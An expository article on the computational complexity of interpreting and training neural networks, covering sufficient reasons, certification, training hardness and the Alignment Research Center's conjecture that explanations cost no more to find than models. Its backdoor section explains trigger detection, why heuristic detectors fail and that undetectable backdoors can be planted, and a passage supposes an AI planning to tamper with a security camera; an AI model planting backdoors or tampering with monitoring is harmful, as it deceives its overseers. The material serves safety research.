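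A bank that replaced its network with a decision tree to make its decisions explainable could therefore find them as hard to explain as before, depending on the detector. If a small decision tree can describe the realistic inputs, as it could for a rule like "never both savings and a guarantor", the complexity classes do not change. For a linear classifier, even a linear detector makes finding the smallest change NP-complete, because the two thresholds can set equal upper and lower limits on a sum, and choosing from given numbers to reach an exact total is a classic NP-complete problem.

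### Every decision at once

A global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the decision for every possible input. For the bank's network, this set is income, record, savings and guarantor.

For circuits, requiring faithfulness on every input raises the problem's complexity from NP to Σ2p. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found that the reverse can hold for input features. For a ReLU network, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ2p-complete for one decision but only coNP-complete for all decisions together. For decision trees, the complexity drops from NP-complete to P. For linear models, it rises from P to coNP-complete, because a feature's contribution is easy to read off for one input, but explaining all decisions requires considering that feature in combination with every setting of the others.

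The problem is easier for networks because there is only one minimal global sufficient reason to find. Suppose A and B are both global sufficient reasons, and two inputs agree on the features A and B share. Then a third input can match the first on A and the second on B. It gets the same decision as the first because they agree on A, and the same decision as the second because they agree on B. The first two inputs therefore get the same decision, so any two global sufficient reasons can be cut down to the features they share.

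A single decision can have many minimal sufficient reasons. If a model approves applicants who tick at least 10 of 20 boxes, and someone ticks all 20, then any 10 of those ticks form a minimal sufficient reason for the approval, which gives 184,756 different reasons.

With only one minimal set, there is no need to search through combinations. A researcher can take the features one at a time and ask a verification program whether each can ever affect the decision, which takes one query per feature. (The uniqueness argument needs every combination of features to count as an input. If two features always have the same value in practice, and the decision depends on that value, either one is enough by itself on realistic inputs.)

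The result may not explain much, though. A feature belongs in the global reason if it changes the decision for even one conceivable input, so an image classifier's global reason could include every pixel. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax the requirement by averaging. They treat all the kinds of explanation above as one task, which is to find a small set S of features whose score v(S) reaches a chosen level δ. The score is the probability that fixing the features in S preserves the decision (or, for contrastive reasons, that changing them flips it), either for one input or averaged over many.

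On average, predictability is monotonic, meaning that knowing more about the applicants never makes the network's decision harder to predict. The network treats two randomly chosen possible applicants of the bank alike 51% of the time, and this rises to 58% if the two have the same income status. For a particular applicant, though, knowing more can make the decision harder to predict, as the high income did.

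As with circuits, a monotonic score means that greedy removal always ends at a minimal set. Bassan and colleagues conclude that when the average is over a fixed dataset, an algorithm can find such a set in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. For a single decision by a network, the same task is NP-hard. If the features are also independent, a greedy method can find an averaged contrastive reason that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor of roughly the logarithm of the dataset's size. For single decisions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

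Their paper calls the averaged explanations global, but an average over a known dataset is a local claim in the sense used here. The average also doesn't explain the one refusal the applicant wanted to know about.

### A rule for certification

Certifying a network means proving that it has some property. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) gives a rule for assigning such properties to complexity classes based on the order of "there is" and "for all" in their definitions.

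The rule applies when the rest of the definition consists of linear conditions, meaning equations and inequalities in which no unknown multiplies another. A ReLU network fits because y = max(0, z) means "either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0". Writing this out for every neuron turns the network into a list of linear conditions about as long as the network. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that a property defined this way is in NP if it has a single "there is" and in coNP if it has a single "for all". Each alternation between the two adds a level in a ladder of classes called the polynomial hierarchy.

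| Property | Form | Complexity for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a given input never lowers the output | for all inputs | coNP-complete |
| The output does not depend on the secret inputs | for all inputs | coNP-complete |
| Some trigger forces a chosen answer | there is a trigger, for all inputs | Σ2p-complete |
| No input is safe from small changes | for all inputs, there is a change | second level at most; hardness open |

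The bank's check that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal belongs in the first row.

The order of the quantifiers gives only an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, and proving that the problem is as hard as its form suggests takes a separate argument. For example, the smallest global sufficient reason has the form "there is a set such that, for all inputs", but the problem drops to coNP because the minimal set is unique. The rule also requires the weights to be known numbers. If they are unknown, as they are in training, they multiply other unknowns and the problem no longer fits this hierarchy, as the next section explains.

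### A formula as a network with 17 nodes

The hardness proofs rely on networks that encode logical formulas. The translation in the first section works for inputs of 0 and 1, but real networks also accept 0.3, and an input like that might reach outputs that no true-or-false assignment could. Wurm uses a construction that prevents this. Take a formula with three variables and two clauses:

(a or b or c) and (a or not b or c)

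The network has one input for each variable. The first hidden layer has four nodes per variable, two for the variable and two for its negation:

- value of "a" = 2·max(0, a − ½) − 2·max(0, a − 1)
- value of "not a" = 2·max(0, ½ − a) − 2·max(0, −a)

If a is 1, these values are 1 and 0, and if a is 0, they are 0 and 1. An input of 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0, and an input of ½ gives 0 for both. The two values are never both positive, so making a variable partly true and partly false has no advantage over setting it to 0 or 1.

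The second hidden layer has two nodes per clause. If s is the sum of the clause's three terms, the clause gets the value max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), which is s capped at 1. A single output node adds up the clauses. Not counting the inputs, the network has 12 nodes for the variables, 4 for the clauses and 1 for the output, or 17 in total. In general, n variables and m clauses need 4n + 2m + 1 nodes.

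On the input (1, 1, 0), the first clause has a sum of 2, which the cap reduces to 1, and the second has a sum of 1. Both clauses are true, so the output is 2. On (0, 1, 0), the first clause is true and the second is false, so the output is 1. When every input value is 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses. For any other input, rounding each value to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

As with the simpler translation, a fast way to tell whether any such network's output can reach the number of clauses in its formula would also solve SAT fast. Certifying that the output always stays below a limit is therefore coNP-hard.

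### Detecting a backdoor trigger

A network with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels in one corner, in which case it gives the answer an attacker chose. Detecting a trigger in a given patch of the image requires deciding whether some pattern in that patch makes the network give that answer for every image that contains it.

The 17-node network shows why this is harder than certifying a limit. Suppose the network gives the attacker's answer whenever its output is below 1.5, and the patch consists of the inputs a and c. Setting both to 0 is a trigger, because the first clause is then true only if b is true, and the second only if b is false, so the output can't reach 2 whatever b is. If the patch contains only a, there is no trigger, because setting c to 1 makes both clauses true.

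A trigger exists exactly when some setting of the patch variables makes the rest of the formula impossible to satisfy. Deciding whether such a setting exists is Σ2p-complete for arbitrary formulas, and Wurm proves that trigger detection is also Σ2p-complete when each pixel in the patch takes one of finitely many values.

A robustness check asks whether the network keeps its answer on every input in some region. This question uses only a "for all" quantifier, so it is in coNP. If a polynomial number of these checks were always enough to detect triggers, a polynomial-time algorithm with access to an NP solver could solve every problem in Σ2p, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to the class of problems that such algorithms can solve. Most theorists believe this does not happen.

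Testing every pattern separately answers the question with an exponential number of checks. This is manageable with a good verification program for a patch of 3 × 3 black or white pixels, which has only 512 patterns, but a 10 × 10 patch has about 10³⁰.

Detection tools such as Neural Cleanse use heuristics to find likely trigger patterns and then test them. Some let pixel values vary continuously so that they can follow a gradient, and Wurm argues that this changes the problem. The formula "u or not u" is always true, so the network built from it has no trigger made of 0s and 1s. But setting u to ½ gives both terms the value 0, so a continuous search would report a trigger. Wurm suggests that this may be why such tools sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. So far this explanation rests on the constructed example, with no experiment on trained networks. It is not yet known whether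 detecting continuous triggers is also Σ2p-hard.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient program can detect. Σ2p-completeness alone does not show that any particular planted backdoor is hard to find.

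## The reply that training is intractable in theory too

Theorems, some from the 1980s, show that training is also computationally hard, yet engineers train enormous networks every day. Anyone who expects interpretation to fail because of the theorems about circuits and explanations needs to explain why similar theorems about training were such a poor guide to practice.

### Three neurons are enough

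In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest proved that training is NP-complete even for a network with only three neurons. Two hidden neurons receive all the inputs, and a third combines their outputs. Each neuron outputs one of two values, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The training problem is to decide whether any weights give the right output for every example in a list.

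Their proof starts from a puzzle about splitting a set, which is itself NP-complete. Suppose an office wants to divide its staff into two teams so that no committee ends up entirely on one team. The network gets one input per employee, and the training data contain:

- an input of all zeros, which the network should accept;
- each employee alone, which it should reject;
- each committee, with a 1 for every member, which it should accept.

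Six more examples, on three extra inputs, in effect force the network to accept an input only when both hidden neurons do. Since the network must reject each lone employee, at least one hidden neuron must reject that employee. The employees whom the first hidden neuron rejects form one team, and the rest, all of whom the second rejects, form the other. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, so if it accepts all zeros but rejects each member of a committee alone, it also rejects the whole committee. The network has to accept every committee, so no committee can sit entirely on one team. Weights that fit the data therefore give a valid split, and any valid split gives weights that fit.

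Blum and Rivest also report Stephen Judd's result that training larger and less regular networks remains NP-complete even if the networks have to be right on only two thirds of the examples.

They pointed out that changing the network might avoid the problem, because data that are hard to fit with one network may be easy to fit with another. Training is again NP-complete if the third neuron accepts when exactly one of the hidden neurons does and each input can take three values. But a single neuron can fit the same data if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming trains a single neuron in polynomial time. For 100 inputs, this means adding about 5,000 products.

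### When the weights are real numbers

A threshold neuron with binary inputs never needs very precise weights, but a ReLU network passes exact values from layer to layer, so the precision of its weights can matter. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that training with real-valued weights is as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ.

Training data can express equations. If a signal passes through a connection of weight x and then one of weight y, the output is xy times the input. A training example with input 1 and correct output 1 therefore forces xy = 1. Equations of this form, together with sums such as x + y = z, can express every problem in ∃R.

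Abrahamsen and colleagues left out connections to make their networks hard to train. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that the same networks would be easy to train with all the connections in place, because their neurons are linear (they pass on their totals unchanged). They proved that training is also ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer. For some datasets of whole numbers, only irrational weights give a perfect fit. With one output instead of two, the problem is only NP-complete.

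Wurm explains that the extra difficulty comes from multiplying unknowns. In a trained network, a neuron might compute 3y + 1, where y is the value of an earlier neuron. This is a linear condition on y. During training, the 3 is an unknown weight w, and y depends on other unknown weights, so wy is a product of unknowns. The conditions become polynomial equations, which are typical of problems in ∃R rather than the polynomial hierarchy.

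To isolate this effect, Wurm considers networks whose neurons are all linear. With fixed weights, the standard verification questions about these networks are in P. But suppose each weight may vary within a tiny interval, as it does on analog chips. Deciding whether some combination of weights and inputs produces a forbidden output is then ∃R-complete. The problem involves no ReLUs and no optimisation, so the products alone make it hard. (The proof does need some weights to appear on two connections, and Wurm leaves open what happens without this.)

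The same explanation fits the difference between one output and two. A positive factor can move through a ReLU, since 2·max(0, z) = max(0, 2z). If a hidden neuron has one outgoing connection, we can therefore move the size of that connection's weight into the neuron's incoming weights and leave only a plus or minus sign. In a network with one hidden layer, the incoming weights multiply known data, so no unknown weight multiplies another. If the neuron has two outgoing connections, we can in general move the size of only one of their weights, and the other weight still multiplies the unknown incoming weights.

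### Cases where training is tractable

Deeper networks are also easier to train when each hidden neuron has at most one outgoing connection. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023) give a polynomial-time algorithm for such ReLU networks of any fixed size, including those with several hidden layers and several outputs. They can also convert any fixed-size network into one of the same depth that can compute at least as much and that their algorithm can train. It is not known whether every fixed-size network can be trained in polynomial time without this conversion.

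For linear networks, they found that training is efficient if the wiring meets a condition they call an untangling. The condition requires a separate block of neurons for each input and each output.

Some of these algorithms are called polynomial but are too slow to use even on small networks. An earlier method by Arora and colleagues trains a network with one hidden layer and one output in roughly 2ᵏ·nᵈᵏ steps, where k is the number of hidden neurons, d the number of inputs and n the number of examples. With 10 neurons, 2 inputs and 1,000 examples, that is about 10⁶³ steps.

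The exponential dependence on k is at least partly due to the difficulty of training itself. Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that training is NP-hard even with two inputs, one output and one hidden layer. With two inputs, each example is a point on a plane with a target height. In their construction, the network's output is zero except along raised strips. Each strip uses four hidden neurons, and the data restrict it to a few angles. Choosing the angles amounts to solving a logic puzzle.

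Their result depends on the network having fewer hidden neurons than there are examples. With at least one neuron per example, a perfect fit is easy to find as long as no input appears with two different outputs. An algorithm can order the examples along a direction in which no two coincide, and give each one a neuron that outputs zero until the input passes the previous example. It can then set the outgoing weights one at a time in that order, because each weight corrects the output at its own example without changing the output at earlier ones. The resulting network may still do badly on new inputs.

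### Weights with a limited number of digits

Computers store each weight in a limited number of binary digits, so they cannot store a solution that needs irrational weights. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) shows that training ReLU networks of any depth is NP-complete when the weights must be fractions whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The weights are the certificate, and running the network on the data checks them quickly.

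Polynomial activations, such as squaring, make even this check hard. Starting from 2, a hundred layers of squaring produce a number with about 10³⁰ binary digits. Its digits are easy to predict, because all but the first are zeros. But a network that can square can also multiply any two numbers, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), so it can carry out a long calculation whose result is too long to write down. Finding a given digit of such a result is #P-hard. Doron-Arad and Mossel use this to prove that training deep networks with polynomial activations is #P-hard, even if every value in the network stays below a fixed limit.

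The same numbers arise in gradient descent. For ReLU networks, computing one step exactly takes polynomial time. For networks with polynomial activations, probably no efficient algorithm can determine even whether a slope is positive or negative, though the evidence rests partly on an algebraic conjecture.

The #P-hardness proof picks out a single digit by using an unusual loss function (the formula that scores the network's errors). A standard loss gives a somewhat weaker result. Real hardware also rounds the values that neurons pass on, and training is NP-complete again when those values are rounded to a fixed number of digits. NP-completeness is therefore the most realistic of these classifications for the networks people train, although Doron-Arad and Mossel say their own model is still some way from practice.

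### Training and interpretation side by side

| Complexity | Training | Interpretation of ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| In P | Fitting data exactly with at least one hidden neuron per example | Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input |
| NP-complete | Three threshold neurons; ReLU networks with finite-precision weights | Finding a sufficient circuit of bounded size for one input; finding the smallest change that flips a decision |
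| coNP-complete | – | Checking a sufficient reason; certifying that raising an input never lowers the output |
| Σ2p-complete | – | Finding a sufficient circuit of bounded size for every input; finding a small sufficient reason for one decision; detecting a backdoor trigger |
| #P-hard | Deep networks with polynomial activations and finite-precision weights | Counting the sufficient circuits of bounded size |
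| ∃R-complete | Fully connected ReLU networks with real weights and at least two outputs | Deciding whether small errors in the weights can cause a forbidden output |

With finite-precision weights, training a ReLU network and finding a small circuit for one input are both NP-complete. Each problem translates into the other in polynomial time, so their complexity classes give no reason to call either one harder.

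Finding a small circuit that works on every input is harder than this kind of training unless NP equals coNP, which most theorists believe is false. The circuit problem is Σ2p-complete, and Σ2p contains all of coNP, so if the problem were in NP, every problem in coNP would be too.

With real weights, training is harder than finding a small circuit for one input if ∃R is larger than NP, as theorists suspect. Abrahamsen and colleagues think this helps explain why engineers train networks by gradient descent rather than with SAT solvers, which work well on many NP-complete problems. A researcher looking for a local circuit can try a SAT solver.

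Nobody knows how the difficulty of training with real weights compares with that of finding global circuits. ∃R and Σ2p both contain NP and lie inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Beyond that, Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) call the relation between ∃R and the polynomial hierarchy "wide open" in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*.

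Training networks with polynomial activations is #P-hard, but this doesn't establish that training is harder than interpretation. By a theorem of Toda, a fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including the search for global circuits in ReLU networks. That comparison is between two different kinds of network, though, and anyone interpreting a network with polynomial activations would have to deal with the same unmanageable numbers.

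None of these comparisons is between training a network and interpreting that same network. The two kinds of problem take different inputs, and the translation between them turns a dataset into a network other than the one a developer would get by training on that dataset. Knowing that both problems are NP-complete therefore doesn't help the developer predict how long finding circuits in the trained network will take. This fits the earlier warning from Adolfi and colleagues.

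### The argument from training's success

Blum and Rivest took their theorem as support for the view that training is intrinsically difficult. This fit experience at the time, when back-propagation, the standard way of calculating the slopes for gradient descent, was very slow. By 2022, Bertschinger and colleagues could write that gradient descent trains networks with millions of neurons, though in general without guarantees about its running time or result. The 1988 theorem still holds, but it turned out to have little bearing on the networks and data that engineers use.

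One argument for optimism about interpretation is that training is intractable in the worst case but works anyway, so worst-case hardness does not show that a task will fail in practice. The hardness theorems about circuits and explanations are also worst-case results, so they do not show that interpretation will fail.

This reply works as a rebuttal. Adolfi and colleagues agree that their results should not "paralyze" efforts to interpret networks. They also point to evidence that there is a limit to how good heuristics for intractable problems can get, and that people often underestimate this limit. But training is also intractable, and whatever limit applies to it hasn't prevented a great deal of success.

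The argument gives much less reason to expect that interpretation will succeed. Some problems are hard on typical instances as well as in the worst case, and encryption relies on such problems. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are an example from interpretation, and the networks containing them can be trained efficiently.

Training also works well in practice partly because engineers select networks that train well. Bertschinger and colleagues note that engineers usually design architectures to make training easier. Engineers also abandon designs that train badly, so the networks in use are favourable cases for training. Far less effort has gone into choosing designs that are easy to interpret, and there is no obvious reason to expect networks that are easy to train to be easy to interpret too.

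### Is training easier because good enough will do?

A common reply to the optimist is that training is more forgiving. Engineers can measure the loss at every step and accept any weights that work well enough. A global explanation has to hold on every input, and researchers have not agreed on a loss function for explanations, although the next section describes some attempts to define one.

Settling for good-enough weights does not by itself avoid the hardness theorems. Froese and Hertrich show that it is hard to decide whether a perfect fit exists. An algorithm that always came within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible error would settle that question, because it would have to reach zero error whenever a perfect fit exists. Setting a higher target error does not help either, because adding contradictory examples can force every network to make that much error. Less is known about getting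 within a small fixed amount of the lowest error. Abrahamsen and colleagues do not know whether that is hard for their networks, and Froese and Hertrich expect their proof to extend to some versions of the problem but have not shown this.

It probably helps engineers more that they can change the problem. The hardness proofs for training fix the size of the network, just as the proofs for circuits limit the size of the circuit. An engineer whose network can't fit the data can add neurons. Finding the smallest network for a given function is NP-hard for any fixed number of inputs and outputs, as Lee proved, but an engineer rarely needs the smallest. A researcher can allow larger circuits too, and the search gets easier, but the circuit becomes less useful as an explanation. (Adding neurons can't be the whole reason why training works. Language models learn from trillions of words with far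 fewer neurons than that.)

Being able to measure the loss is an advantage. Suppose training stalls when the network still gets 5% of its examples wrong. The engineer knows this figure, can estimate the error on new inputs by testing some, and may decide that the network is good enough to use. Now suppose a researcher has a circuit that should match the network on every input, and the two agree on 10,000 random inputs. The researcher can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.03% of inputs drawn the same way. But if each input is 300 bits long, 0.03% of the possible inputs is more than 10⁸⁶, and the researcher can't tell from the tests whether the circuit fails on any of them.

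This difference arises because the circuit must work on every input. If a researcher only wants a circuit that matches the network on a dataset, the rate of disagreement and the size of the circuit are both easy to measure, and a good-enough circuit may be acceptable. That task is much more like training, so the success of training gives some reason for optimism about it.

Engineers do not meet the stricter standard in training either. They check that a trained network has a low error on a sample of inputs, but they do not normally prove that it is right on all of them. Finding weights that make a network correct on every input is a problem of the form "there are weights such that, for all inputs", in which unknown weights multiply unknown values. Wurm places a problem of this kind, repairing a network that has failed certification, at the second level of a hierarchy built on ∃R as the polynomial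 hierarchy is built on NP. Gradient descent has no track record of solving that problem, so its success on datasets is little evidence that researchers will find explanations that hold on every input.

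## The conjecture that an explanation costs no more to find than the model

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, think interpreting a network may be much closer in difficulty to training it than the hardness theorems suggest. They conjecture that whenever one algorithm can find a network, another can find an explanation of it in at most a constant multiple of the same time. ARC's explanations, which differ from circuits and sufficient reasons, are meant to help a program predict how often the network will do something, and they can be as large and unreadable as the network itself.

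### Two searches side by side

Paul Christiano set out the basic argument in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). If researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scored explanations, finding good ones would be a search with a computable objective, as training is. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. If 175 billion parameters are also enough to write down why it tends to use "happy" and "smile" together, there are no more possible explanations to search than possible models.

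That is enough for exhaustive search, because trying every string of 100 bits takes 2¹⁰⁰ attempts whether the strings encode models or explanations. A local search makes small random changes to a model and keeps those that lower its loss, so the argument has to work for each step. Whenever the model changes, the matching correction to the explanation must be no larger than the change. Christiano finds it very plausible that an argument that works for local search would extend to gradient descent, but does not show this.

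The premise about size is false, however, and Christiano gives a counterexample. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and fixed rules set its next state from the number of its live neighbours. About 200 bits are enough to state the rules. Someone who runs the game from a random start might notice that two events on the grid occur together more often than they would by chance. The cause might be a glider, a small group of live cells that travels across the grid, or a moving pattern of 250 cells. Describing the larger pattern could take more bits than stating the rules, and other patterns are larger still.

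Christiano's revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. Gliders cause a noticeable correlation only if they often form by chance somewhere on the grid. A search that examines random patches of cells, using as much computation as the simulation, should therefore find a glider about as soon as the simulation produces one. In 2022, Christiano had neither a strong argument for the revised conjecture in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

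If the conjecture is false, other approaches to AI safety may face problems too. For example, suppose an AI plans actions and predicts what a security camera will show. Some of its plans keep people safe, while others tamper with the camera. Christiano argues that explaining the AI's predictions is closely related to telling these plans apart. If no efficient method can tell them apart, developers could not train a program to do it even with perfectly labelled examples.

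### Three one-in-a-million events

The 2022 argument lacked a way to score explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes one, by which an explanation is good if it lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same length of time.

An average can be worth knowing. If a second program labels each of the network's actions 1 for catastrophic and 0 for harmless, the average label is the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the label is 1 only when three conditions hold at once, each holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one, or 31,700 years at a million runs a second. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million runs each, and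 multiply them. Three million runs take three seconds. (The answer would be rough, because each condition would turn up only about once. With 100 times as many runs, each of the three estimates would typically be within about 10%.)

The reduction in computation depends on the three conditions being independent. If one hidden trigger caused all of them, a catastrophe would happen on one input in a million, a trillion times more often than the estimate, but measuring each condition separately would give the same results as if they were independent. The explanation therefore has to correctly describe how the parts are related.

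ARC expects real networks to contain structure far more complicated than this, too complicated for anyone to understand in full. It therefore wants explanations written in a formal language that an algorithm can use, and lets them be as long as a constant multiple of the network's size. Explanations then no longer have to be small enough for people to read, which is the requirement that made circuits hard to find.

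### Matching what sampling can do

ARC also requires the estimate to be mechanistic, meaning the program deduces it from the network's weights instead of extrapolating from sampled runs. Suppose a first analysis suggests that a network with n input bits outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. A sampling program would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic program would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in its analysis yet implies that the other inputs behave the same way. It can estimate 1 only if it is given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

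Suppose we want to estimate how often the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" outputs true when each variable is independently true half the time. A crude mechanistic estimate treats the two brackets as independent and gives ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets. With an explanation that lists the shared variable, we can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

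A circuit's average output can be partly accidental. For example, a circuit might have 100 input bits, of which only the first ten matter, and happen to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. If an explanation identifies the ten bits, a program can try all 1,024 settings and get the exact average. If it only has time to try 512 of them, its estimate will be only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC's general claim is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling, though it expects them to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

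ARC calls this claim the matching sampling principle. If someone averages 1/ε² random runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of its weights has an explanation of limited length, such that the estimator

- takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs,
- has a squared error no larger than sampling's, and
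- is mechanistic.

The definition so far would allow an explanation that just contains the answer. ARC prevents this by dividing the input into a context and a remainder. The estimator receives a random context and has to estimate the average over the remainder, and its error has to match sampling's only on average over contexts. A 100-bit context has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, too many for the explanation to list an answer for each.

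None of this contradicts the hardness theorems. To decide whether a network with 300 binary inputs ever outputs 1, an estimator would have to distinguish a probability of 0 from a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. At that precision, the estimator can take about as long as trying every input would and still satisfy the principle.

### Explaining while training

An explanation that exists but that nobody can find is of little use, so ARC has a second version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain". It goes as follows:

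1. Take any training algorithm. It receives a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and produces a trained network.
2. For this training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm. It receives the same seed and produces an explanation, and its running time is at most a constant multiple of the training time.
3. An estimator that receives the network and the explanation meets the three conditions above, with its error averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

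The seed determines the whole training run, so the explaining algorithm can follow the run and update the explanation each time the weights change. If this takes as long as training, it doubles the total cost, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. But a constant multiple could also mean 1,000 times the cost of training, which no developer could afford for a frontier model.

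The explaining algorithm watches training because the finished weights may not be enough. ARC, in a 2026 overview of its research by one of its staff, points to a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible. It rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of several equivalent programs the code came from. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case, whereas someone who had followed the training could have recorded each piece of structure as it formed. (The next section covers ARC's theorem on a related problem, defending against backdoors.)

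The explanation does not have to be checkable. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is high by chance. No deeper reason exists, so the explaining algorithm can only report that the network was lucky, and the estimator has to use that report without verifying it. ARC accepts this because the accuracy guarantee covers the whole procedure, averaged over seeds. Its estimates are therefore weaker than compact proofs, discussed in a later section, which guarantee a bound on a network's accuracy.

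### Whether there is always a reason

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) bases the programme on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that the explanation is not much harder to find than the phenomenon.

The argument that explanations exist comes mainly from mathematics and physics. When a computation gives a surprising result, such as billiard balls gathering on one side of a table, people have nearly always eventually worked out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. ARC's overview gives the example of reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. A random reversible circuit on ten bits should behave like a random shuffle of 1,024 items, so the chance that it leaves every input unchanged is about 1 in 10²⁶⁴⁰. Anyone who found such a circuit would look for a reason, and might discover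 that its second half undoes its first.

In 2025, ARC turned the idea into a conjecture precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits on 3n bits with the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that form, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a typical circuit should have about 2ⁿ exceptions. A circuit with none would be a very surprising coincidence. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that some polynomial-time checker accepts a polynomial-length explanation for every circuit with this property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, which is unlikely.

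David Matolcsi, a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, suggests the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to the general principle. The conjecture says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but the ARC researchers who looked for a simple reason did not find one.

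Christiano thinks explanations very likely exist but puts the chance that they are no harder to find than the model at less than 50-50. The argument for the conjecture is again historical. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand, so if gradient descent can discover far more complex behaviour, perhaps it can explain that too. This history suggests that explanations are usually found. It is weaker evidence about how hard they are to find, because it does not show how much work each explanation took compared with the discovery, and ARC's conjecture is about that comparison.

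### Random networks

ARC has tested its ideas mostly on networks with random weights. These networks have no learned structure, so the explanation can be empty and the estimator works from the weights alone.

The average output of a single ReLU neuron can be estimated without sampling. If the neuron's total z follows the standard bell curve, the average of max(0, z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 340,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.001. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of calculation to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They describe the values in each layer by statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones measure how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. Starting from the known distribution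 of the inputs, the algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before and leaves out the ones too small to matter.

For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activations, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer and ε is a sufficiently small target error. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm's advantage grows with network width. In their experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to lose to sampling when tracking cumulants up to the fourth order.

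Sampling is weakest on rare events, and that is where ARC most wants to improve on it. The same paper replaces the last activation with a threshold that a neuron rarely exceeds, and compares methods that use about as much arithmetic as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling provides almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000.

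These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

ARC has had similar success with some random counting problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Counting them exactly is a #P problem, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes an algorithm that approximates the count. It adds the clauses one at a time and simplifies the result after each, keeping the information most likely to affect the final answer. The algorithm roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, both on this problem and on estimating the probability that every neuron in a random one-layer network is active. It is further behind on a third problem,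 counting the ways to pick a 1 from every row of a random grid of 0s and 1s with no two in the same column.

### Thirty-two layers

The cumulant method handles deep networks poorly, and in 2026 ARC opened the problem to outsiders through its White-Box Estimation Challenge, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 for the later rounds. Contestants receive the weights of a random network and estimate its average outputs within a computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

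The first prize round used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey, reports that sampling and its refinements led the published entries by August 2026. It also reports one team's finding that ARC's third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at depth 4 but only 1.3 times better, and unstable, at depth 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes, which is unsurprising because 256 neurons have 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, fourth-order cumulants before allowing for symmetry.

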